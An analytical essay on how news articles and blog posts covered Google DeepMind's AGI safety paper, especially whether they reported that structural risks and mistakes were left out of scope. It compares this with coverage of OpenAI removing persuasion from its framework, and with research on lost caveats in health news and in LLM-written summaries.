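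| | Names the four areas | Reports that two are excluded | Gives the reasons | Reports that governance is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nolan | Yes | No | No | No |
| SiliconANGLE | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Decoder | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Clark | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six pieces name the four areas, but only Mowshowitz clearly reports the exclusions, the reasons for them and the absence of governance. The Decoder reports part of this, noting in an image caption that the current focus is on the first two areas. The sample is small and hand-picked, so the proportions could be quite different across all the coverage.

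Some of the articles imply that the paper covers all four areas. According to Axios, Google discusses the concerns in each category and "offers ways to reduce the risks", including "societal shifts and policy changes". There is some basis for this, since the paper suggests four measures against mistakes, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told Axios that AGI "can and should be regulated". But someone who read the Axios article would expect the paper to contain policy proposals, which the researchers deliberately left to others.

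Clark, an informed reader who has led Anthropic's policy team, writes that DeepMind "tackles four main classes of risk" and describes a detailed set of interventions, but his examples all concern misuse and misalignment. SiliconANGLE calls the paper a "comprehensive framework" and gives economic disruption as an example of structural risk. A reader worried about losing a job could easily conclude, wrongly, that the paper has a plan for job losses.

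Nolan describes the strategy as focused on preventing misuse, which also leaves out misalignment. The article defines mistakes as failures caused by "design or training flaws", but the paper counts harm as misalignment if the reason for it lies in the model's training. The article's definition therefore changes which harms the plan appears to cover and which it appears to exclude. Nolan quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who warns that superhuman AI threatens "social and political upheaval". Much of that upheaval would be structural, but the article does not mention that the plan sets structural risks aside.

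Nolan did report a different limit, quoting the passage in which the researchers leave it to society to decide which harms count as severe. So journalists do not ignore every statement about scope. But this one came with a warning about risks that could "permanently destroy humanity", which is more dramatic than a sentence about what a paper does not cover.

Some of the writers seem to have relied on the company's own summary. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder both call the paper "comprehensive", as the blog post does. Both also refer to "accidents", the post's word for what the researchers mostly call mistakes, and so does Clark, who links to the post and the paper. These writers may have missed the exclusions because they worked from the summary. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Nolan quotes the paper itself.

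Lack of space was probably another reason. Three of the five shorter pieces have headlines that give 2030 as a date by which AGI might arrive. The researchers called that date plausible but were "highly uncertain" about timing. Nolan's article explains this, but its headline says the paper "predicts" AGI by then. Since that headline left out a qualification about the main news, it isn't surprising that whole articles left out one about two less exciting risk areas.

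### Readers who did notice

In a section headed "That's Not My Department", Mowshowitz approves of the exclusions. He argues that Google is in no position to govern AI, and that the virtuous thing is to describe the whole problem and say which parts the company is working on. He also stresses that solving alignment is "necessary but not sufficient", because it would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

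Because the researchers gave reasons for what they left out, Mowshowitz could argue with them. They deferred goal drift because they thought it would not happen soon, and he suspects they were already wrong. They thought ordinary engineering would deal with mistakes, but he expects increasingly important mistakes for a long time. He also doubts their assumption that AI will not make large sudden jumps, and points to the jumps from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One of the researchers replied in the comments on a forum copy of his post, *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, that their approach is meant to handle jumps larger than those.

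Mowshowitz also found problems that the researchers had not declared out of scope:

- A person may hand over more and more decisions to an assistant and end up worse off, although nobody misused it and it made no mistake. The paper's authors would presumably call this structural, but it can happen between one person and one AI system.
- A user may honestly ask for the wrong thing, and the AI system may do exactly what the user wanted.
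- A system's designers may give it a bad goal, by mistake or on purpose. He was not sure where this belonged in the paper's scheme.

The last of these is close to the omitted case of harm that the developer intends. So a careful reader can find a case that the definitions exclude, but the reader who did so had worked through the whole classification and tried cases that might not fit.

Another reader copied passages from the paper onto a forum for future reference, including both exclusions and the reasons given for them. The reader also noted that the paper leaves out research that would take longer to produce results, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI safety.

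The researchers had also posted their own summary on a forum, with the exclusions in full, but commenters mostly discussed whether AI systems can really help humans judge other AI systems, and whether Google DeepMind's leaders would pay for costly safety measures. One praised the plan for dealing with misuse and misalignment, which describes its scope accurately, but did not mention the exclusions. Another asked whether the company would halt its most advanced research if it could not show that a system was safe, which the researchers had not promised, and whether the safety team could veto a release.

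Noticing an exclusion also matters less to a reader who does not trust the document. One commenter on the forum copy was inclined to dismiss such plans as "nice-sounding non-binding PR" because they never seem to recommend anything that would get in the way of racing ahead. Someone replied that official documents can still make governments take seriously ideas that would otherwise sound like science fiction. If so, dangers left out of the company's plan may not get that attention.

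### What an omission proves

A writer who leaves an exclusion out of an article may still have understood it. The clearest example is the blog post, whose four authors, Dragan, Shah, Flynn and Legg, all worked on the paper and so knew what was out of scope. Jack Clark may also have known about the exclusion and thought it unimportant for a short item about how strange it is that AI companies warn the public about their own products.

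None of the five shorter pieces states the exclusions clearly, but this is weak evidence of misunderstanding. Suppose everyone who wrote one fully understood the exclusions and had a one-in-four chance of finding room to state them clearly. The chance that none would do so is 0.75^5, or about 24%, so the coverage is quite compatible with full understanding. Axios suggests that the paper offers remedies in every category. This is somewhat stronger evidence of a misunderstanding, because lack of space does not explain it, though it may just be a loose summary.

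The coverage is much better evidence of what readers could learn than of what its writers knew. Someone who read only SiliconANGLE's article would not have learned that structural risks were out of scope. Many people do rely on summaries. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a lawyer working on AI governance thanked him, having planned to read the paper before seeing how long it was. His post reported the exclusions. A lawyer who relied on an article that left them out, and went on to advise a government, might have told officials that Google DeepMind was already dealing with structural risks. A handover can fail in this way even when the company has stated it openly, because the people who are supposed to take over the problem never hear about it.

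### When an omission makes news

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework less than two weeks after Google DeepMind's paper came out, and this omission did get attention. Goldman and Kahn opened their Fortune article with it and asked outside experts what they thought. Their headline, that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk", goes too far, since OpenAI had said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and monitoring. Readers of the article learned that persuasion had been removed, though those who saw only the headline may have misunderstood why.

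One possible explanation is that journalists report the removal of a risk but not its absence from the start. After a deletion, a reporter can compare two versions of a document, point to a date and ask critics whether the company has broken its word. If the risk was never included, there is no earlier version that covers it. The same article offers some support for this hypothesis. Goldman and Kahn do not mention that OpenAI's framework also leaves out slow job loss, which it had never tracked, even though they quote Max Tegmark on the risks AI poses to "our workers".

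Other complaints in the article are also about changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given additional training for a particular purpose. Some members of the European Parliament worried about a draft of the EU's code of practice because it no longer required developers to test for disinformation and threats to democracy, only to consider doing so.

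The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* covers the same update in some detail, listing the five criteria, the categories and the clause about competitors, but it does not mention that persuasion was removed. A writer can therefore explain the rules behind a deletion and still not report it.

However, Mowshowitz wrote about standing exclusions in Google DeepMind's paper, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology noticed one in OpenAI's framework, which applies to "frontier" models. She told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 the day before without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Her example suggests that people may notice a long-standing exclusion once it has a visible result, even if nobody has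 changed the text. Excluding structural risks rarely has such a result, because no single product release reveals the omission.

The two cases also differ because OpenAI is better known to the public than Google DeepMind, and swinging an election is easier to put in a headline than "structural risk". But the subject does not guarantee attention, since Axios led with misalignment when Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework. A fairer test would take several similar companies and compare coverage of those that dropped a given danger from their frameworks with coverage of those that never included it.

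### Lost caveats in science news and AI summaries

Research on health news offers better-controlled evidence on the related question of what happens to scientists' caveats on the way to the public. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original studies and with 668 news stories. When a press release exaggerated the evidence for cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, so it could not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

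Adams and colleagues (2019) tried to test this with a randomized trial, *Claims of causality in health news*. They worked with nine British press offices on 312 press releases and proposed changes to a random selection of them, including adding an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices did not always accept the changes. About a fifth of news stories included such a statement when the press release did, compared with almost none when it didn't. That comparison is no longer random, because the press offices helped decide which releases included the statement. When Adams and colleagues compared the original random groups, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

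Google DeepMind's blog post served as a press release, and it did not state the exclusions. The trial suggests that hardly any articles would then report them, and the five shorter pieces fit that pattern. A clear sentence in the post would probably have helped, though most articles might still have left it out. Adding one would not necessarily have reduced the company's publicity, since the trial found no sign that journalists were less interested in press releases with caveats.

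The comparison with health reporting has limits. Health reporters have a professional reason to look for caveats about cause and effect, because these change what a medical finding means. Reporters may feel less need to mention a safety plan's statement of scope, because it doesn't change the rest of the plan. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their plans look complete, though universities like good publicity too.

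Many people now get their summaries from AI. Mowshowitz joked that the paper was so long that "you have to use Gemini", Google's own model. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten models and compared 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader than the evidence allowed. For example, "the treatment worked for the patients in this trial" might become "the treatment works". Most of the models overgeneralized even when they were told to be accurate, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries written by people.

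This error is similar to leaving out an exclusion, because in both cases the summary covers more than the original did. But the models in the study overgeneralized findings about patients or experiments, and a sentence that says "out of scope" may be easier for a model to keep than a limit that a reader has to infer from the past tense. The models are also now well over a year old. Newer models did worse than older ones in the study, so it would be unwise to assume that the problem has gone away, but these figures don't show how a current model would summarize a safety plan.

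All three studies also measured what a text contained, not what readers took from it. Researchers would have to ask readers whether they believe a claim that a company's safety plan is "comprehensive" or assume that the plan leaves plenty out.
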